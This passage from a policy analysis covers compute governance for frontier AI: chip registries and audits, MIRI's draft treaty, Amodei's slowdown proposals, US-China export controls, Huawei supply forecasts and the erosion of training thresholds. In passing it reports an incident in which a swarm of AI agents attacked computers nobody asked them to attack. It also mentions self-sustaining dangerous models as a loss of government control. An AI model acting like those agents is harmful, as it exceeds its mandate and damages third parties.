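Belfield describes how such a system could grow out of existing regulation. A developer would first tell the government about a planned frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment, which a regulator might have to approve. It would protect the weights from theft and let auditors check reports of how it used its data centres. Independent testers would examine the model before release. To check for an undeclared run, an auditor could send queries to randomly chosen chips. A late response would suggest that a chip was running another task, without revealing what the task was.

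Belfield's international version would supply chips only to countries with certified regulation. It would begin with a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later use security features on the chips. MIRI's draft also uses access to chips as an incentive, since only members could own large clusters or buy chips freely.

The rules could be enforced at several points in the supply chain. Cloud companies already identify their customers and can suspend accounts, so rules enforced through them would cover developers that rent computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns its data centres, so the same rules would leave it supervising itself. Conditions on chip production would cover both kinds of developer, because Google and the cloud companies depend on the same factories. Developers would have few alternatives, since Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing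 power as Nvidia.

The United States already attaches conditions to licences for selling H200s to China, but those conditions mostly protect American supply. It could add safety tests to them without any new technology. Imposing the same tests on domestic developers would be harder, because they don't need a licence to buy chips.

The European Union puts extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

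A single threshold can also miss important models. Belfield treated 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Rules that applied to any company with a very large cluster would catch more of these models, whatever the size of each training run.

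Conditional access works slowly, because a developer could keep using the chips it already had after a regulator withheld the next shipment. The penalty would grow over a year or two as competitors installed newer chips. In an emergency, a government would need to issue a direct order, such as the one that made Anthropic switch off two models within hours in June 2026.

### Three proposals for slowing AI

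Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to preserve their ability to stop AI development even if they don't yet want to use it. To do this, they would find and monitor large clusters, track new chips, and prevent the development of models that could make later restrictions ineffective. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little now, whereas some changes that could rule out a halt, such as the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

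This is a reasonable case for registries and inspections, which would also be useful for milder regulation. It is a weaker case for stopping training early. Nobody knows which model would be the first dangerous one, so a government determined to avoid it would have to accept much of the harm of a halt to keep the option of halting. MIRI acknowledges that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. It thinks even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses.

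In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes three steps to slow AI development without stopping it. First, independent evaluators would get the same kind of access to a company as its employees have. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei was responding to the speed of recent progress and to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

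In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He called a halt infeasible and undesirable, and said the United States should keep its export controls while talking to China. In December he was slightly more open to a pause. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would support one if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement would last, and that he listed chip export controls among other ways to slow AI. Export controls can slow China, but they would slow the whole world only if American companies didn't use the chips either.

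In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and leave the industry to police itself. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them inside banks. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission could lose their access, and many might hope to work for the company later. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other companies, which partly answers this objection. Reuters reports that six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but this commitment is also voluntary.

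The AI researcher David Krueger would go much further and dismantle the supply chain. Governments would close the most advanced chip factories, buy up existing AI chips, and compensate the owners. He thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in the past decade. With few AI chips left, governments would also have less to monitor.

Barnett and colleagues describe a less drastic version, in which countries stop making new AI chips but keep the ones they have. Rivals could check compliance with satellite images and electricity data, without entering each other's data centres. Barnett and colleagues suggest this halt in production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or research.

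That seems much too optimistic. At the growth rates used earlier (sixfold a year from algorithms and twofold from hardware), three years of progress would take a little over four if hardware stopped improving but algorithms didn't. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers need chips for experiments, but it would last decades only if algorithmic progress also slowed dramatically. This is a strong reason to expect any long halt to require limits on research, which are the hardest part of MIRI's plan to verify.

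### The danger of controlling all the compute

Any government or agency that controlled the world's AI chips would have enormous power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an adviser on American chip export controls, argues that this power could help someone create a permanent dictatorship. The danger would be greatest while democracies were already weakening. A slowdown might therefore replace one catastrophic risk with another.

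The essay also rejects the comparison with uranium. Inspectors can watch a nuclear power station without watching everyone who uses its electricity. AI chips process their users' work directly, so monitoring how they are used could expose the private business of whole industries. The adviser spent months looking for a way to detect only dangerous uses and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The essay still supports some export controls and identity checks on cloud customers.

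MIRI's draft replies that the current course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. The draft would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing them between countries and making their use transparent. This reply is only partly convincing. MIRI doesn't think anyone currently knows how to control a superintelligence, so a company using one to rule can't be its main worry. The draft also shares the most important powers between just two governments, and one of them is a dictatorship.

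The danger is greater with some methods than with others. Officials would learn little about anyone's work from a cap on chip production, and much more from continuous monitoring of computations. A remote off-switch would let them shut down parts of another country's economy, and Ansari expects many countries to reject one. Some researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch, but they haven't worked out the details. Krueger's plan would leave fewer chips for a government to misuse, though someone would still have to stop others from rebuilding the factories.

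The Toda Peace Institute argues that authority over the most dangerous systems should belong to a body with wider legitimacy than a coalition of democracies, with a role for the United Nations. This would make it harder for one country to abuse that authority, but probably also harder to reach decisions quickly.

### Would denying chips to China spoil an agreement?

A global slowdown requires China's consent, while export controls are meant to keep China behind. The Decoder describes the cooperation Amodei proposed in a June 2026 essay as mainly an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might work harder on its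 own chips and suspect that any proposed limit was meant to make the American lead permanent. The Baruch Plan met similar suspicion in 1946.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that if the United States and China are level in AI, their companies will rush to release models and their governments will hesitate to regulate, so safety talks with China have the best chance while the United States is far ahead. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls, together with measures against copying American models, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

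A long lead would help the United States slow down alone. If China is only three months behind, the United States can't spend an extra year on safety without losing its lead. But a lead of a year or more would be hard to get from chips. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the earlier formula for delay implies that a 12-month lead requires 12 times as much computing power as China has, and a 24-month lead requires 144 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China. The measured lag has also been far shorter than the formula predicts. Anthropic's plan would therefore depend heavily on stopping Chinese developers from copying American models and methods.

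A long American lead gives China a reason to want a mutual agreement that limits American companies, but it gives those companies and their government less reason to accept one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggested that rough equality would have made a bargain over the atomic bomb easier. But equal powers can still race each other, so equality alone wouldn't produce an agreement.

Conditional access is a possible compromise. The United States could keep its controls for now and offer to relax them if China accepted inspections and the same training limits as American companies. China would gain something from signing, and the United States could keep its advantage until it could check Chinese compliance. The offer would lose value as China's own chips improved. It would need safeguards against China taking the chips and then leaving the agreement, which is why MIRI's draft is more cautious about sales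 of chipmaking machines than sales of chips.

The two governments are still far from such a bargain. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the countries should keep AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has announced any limit on training or any right to inspect the other's data centres.

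## Projections: how long the chip chokepoint could last

According to the most detailed forecasts, the United States will keep a large lead in computing power until at least 2030. But others may be able to build AI of a given capability before that lead ends, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed.

### Two American policies and four possible gaps

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In its looser scenario, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese firms rent chips through the big American cloud companies, and America's lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 before shrinking. In the stricter scenario, the United States enforces its rules on rented and smuggled chips and withdraws the licences for H200 chip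 sales, which doubles the gap from 6 to 12 times in 2027.

By 2030 the result also depends on how fast Chinese factories expand. The months in brackets come from the earlier delay formula, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times (8 months) | 3 times (5 months) |
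| Strict | 17 times (14 months) | 5 times (8 months) |

Under strict American rules, Chinese firms would have 6% as much compute as the United States, or 20% if growth at home is fast. Under looser rules, they would have 20%, or 33% with fast growth. Fast growth at home and looser American policy therefore matter about equally, each adding 13 or 14 percentage points.

The scenarios vary enforcement and Chinese growth separately, but the two may be linked. Studies of earlier cut-offs found that buyers put more effort into replacing an input after they lost it. If strict enforcement turned slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times, the same as with looser rules and slow growth.

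The other big assumption is how much compute Chinese firms can rent. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade site's report on a South China Morning Post story, cites a forecast that this will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure would match ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has now, from every source. The forecast appeared three weeks before the American rule on rented chips, so much of this growth may not happen if the government enforces it. Some routes remain open, however. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

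Rhodium Group expects a muddled path between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among the president's advisers will keep the government from committing to either. The four figures are therefore better read as limits than as predictions.

### Huawei's chips until 2031

Epoch AI has made the most detailed forecast of Chinese chip supply, though it covers only Huawei. Epoch AI finds that a different problem limits Huawei in each period.

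| Period | Main limit on Huawei | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Supply of high-bandwidth memory | How fast CXMT, China's main memory maker, expands |
| 2028–2029 | Performance of each chip | SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, still has no EUV machines |
| 2030–2031 | Stacking large chips without too many defects | Huawei can apply to AI chips what it learns from phone chips |

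If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power would rise from about 1/200 of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1/100 in 2028. Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors that multiply together, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte. The memory advantage shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but the per-gigabyte advantage grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. The projection assumes that CXMT increases the silicon wafers it uses for such memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

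Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind Nvidia's throughout the projection. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two generations, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package, which gives more chances for something to go wrong. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its chips are already denser.

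Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. In an optimistic case for 2030, with Chinese memory plants growing much faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

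These figures suggest that China would struggle to limit America's compute lead to the 5 times that Rhodium Group projects under strict enforcement. China would need a fifth of America's compute, mostly from its own factories. The comparison is rough, since Huawei isn't China's only chip designer and Nvidia doesn't sell only to Americans. But if Epoch AI is right, strict enforcement would probably leave a gap nearer to 17 times.

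Huawei's plans for after 2030 rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a "1.4-nanometre" process while using much older machines. Defects are the main difficulty. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect rate. A two-chip stack works only if both chips do, so about half of the phone stacks and about 1% of the AI stacks would work. Testing chips before stacking them reduces the waste, but not the number of bad chips. Huawei will practise on phones first and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship one.

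Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together, so the coalition could still create a new chokepoint by controlling them, but it may already be late. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

A working Chinese EUV machine would upset the whole forecast. Epoch AI doesn't expect one to make a difference before 2030.

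### How a training threshold wears away

A training threshold is supposed to stop people from building AI above a certain level, so a country's total compute matters less than how much someone can do with a few chips. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2×10²³ operations in a year, 500 times fewer than 10²⁶. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by *g* each year, such a cluster catches up after this many years:

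years = log 500 / log *g*

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues put it at 3 in 2024, counting only the first, main stage of training, and at 6 in 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's own best guess is 10. The highest figure in common use is 60, from Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability had fallen.

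| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Years until 16 H100s could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 2.7 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 2.2 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.5 |

The training run would then take another year. MIRI assumes the chips run about 2.5 times as fast, which would make these dates three to ten months earlier.

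The 60-fold figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. Scher's results ranged from twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, and a weighted average of such numbers depends heavily on the extremes. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200. A critic objected that two inefficiently trained models had inflated the result. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly train for the tests. But the critic also predicted that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, which Scher also found quite likely.

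The sum also leaves out several things that would slow a small cluster down.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. The improvements it tested that help equally at every size together gave less than a tenfold gain. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design needed 6 times less compute than an older one in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. A group with 16 chips would therefore miss some of the gains that researchers measure on big clusters. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so their results may not hold for runs of 10²³.

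Ho thinks most of the measured progress may come from better data, including text written by larger models. In an early example of distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the larger model's training compute. A hidden group would need a stronger model to distill, but it could download one if developers kept publishing model weights.

**Memory.** Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, so 16 H100s could train a model with about 80 billion weights, although they could run one with a trillion. Groups might overcome this constraint by linking several small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unregistered clusters might be enough to stop them.

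**Research limits.** The calculation assumes that research into better methods continues freely, but the treaty would restrict it too. Without that restriction, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that the largest cluster governments could safely ignore would shrink threefold a year. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. A single discovery can also save a lot of compute at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If research limits reduced yearly progress from sixfold to twofold, the 3.5 years in the table would become 9.

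Regulators could avoid some of this erosion by limiting what a model can do instead of how many operations were used to train it. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A more efficient algorithm wouldn't weaken such a limit. But inspectors couldn't enforce it by counting chips, and text prediction doesn't measure what a model learns in later training.

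### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including models that improve by thinking for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
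| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive on its own | | |
| Politics | | Society depending on AI; power or AI development spreading to more countries | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The five changes that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all concern knowledge or software. He puts chip production in the middle column, and thinks keeping it concentrated would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. The chokepoint could therefore outlast its usefulness for preventing dangerous AI.

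The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some look doubtful. Barnett counts companies' influence as reversible, but a government might find a trillion-dollar industry harder to resist each year. He also argues that nobody will be able to see a point of no return before passing it, so governments can't use his argument to work out how long they have.

One of his recommendations conflicts with the strict policy towards China. He wants countries to discourage chip sales to many small buyers and offer access through large cloud companies instead, since governments can find and monitor large data centres. Rhodium Group's looser scenario offers Chinese customers this kind of access. That narrows the compute gap, but it keeps more of the chips where American inspectors could reach them, which may help a later attempt to slow everyone's AI development.

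### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI systems. Rhodium Group thinks models that can build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. People disagree about how such models would affect the value of chips.

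Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think that AI systems capable of doing AI research could give the leader a decisive advantage, and that the United States should therefore use its compute lead now. The model of research that Tadepalli used shows how this could happen. The earlier result assumed that both countries had the same number of human researchers, and found that a country working alone with a tenth of the compute would make software progress 2.8 times more slowly. Once AI systems did the research, a country with a tenth of the chips would also have a tenth of the researchers, and it would progress a tenth as fast. If the leader's methods became six times as efficient in a year, the follower's would become only 1.2 times as efficient in the same period.

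That example depends on the follower being unable to copy the leader's methods, and China's short lag today suggests that methods spread quickly. A decisive lead would therefore require much better secrecy as well as more chips. Faster progress would also shorten the lead in calendar time. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, a tenfold gap would amount to a lead of six months instead of eleven. The leader could do much more in those months, but governments would have less time to react.

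Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who oppose tighter controls see automated research as an ordinary step in AI's development. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, summarises a related argument from sceptics of the controls: if the most important advances are ten or more years away, China will have its own chip industry by then, and American firms will have lost the revenue for nothing. Much of the dispute is therefore about when those advances will come. Epoch AI's forecast implies that controls will have most of their effect before the early 2030s, which makes them far more valuable to someone who expects decisive advances in 2028 than to someone who expects them in 2040.

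Automated research would mostly make it harder to slow all AI development. Barnett points out that governments can interview a few thousand human researchers, but this would achieve little if AI systems did the research. A stolen or published model could look for better algorithms on a small cluster, and each improvement would make small clusters more useful.

How far this could go depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2 to the power *r*. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, but if *r* is above 1, each round of improvement provides more than enough extra research effort for the next, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many of them are too low, because they assume that software improves only threefold a year. But the estimates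 leave out improvements that work only in large training runs, which would make chips a bottleneck even if AI systems did the research. Ho leans towards a strong bottleneck, and puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at roughly 15%.

Outsiders have little evidence to settle this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined it with unusual access to the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the assessment was published, saying that it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations had seen that evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

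### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated China's progress in making chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 AI chips that year but might make fewer. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000, many with foreign parts. The paper also suggested that Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory speed by the next generation if the trend continued, but Huawei's best chip for 2026 has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300. The paper's main conclusion, that China would not overtake the West in compute within a few years, still looks right.

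Forecasters also don't know how much compute China already has. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this discrepancy arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The compute gap varies by a factor of 2.7 across ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute, but by a factor of only 1.7 between strict and looser policy in Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027.

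Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are the most reliable, because chip and memory plants take years to build and analysts can see many of the orders for their equipment. Forecasts for 2030 depend much more on decisions that governments haven't made, and policy can change quickly. In 2025, the US government reversed its policy on the H20 chip within three months. It is even harder to predict how long a training threshold will remain useful. Ho's 80% range for software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. At the fastest rate, 16 H100s could train a model that matches today's 10²⁶-operation models in under two years, but at the slowest rate this would take nine.
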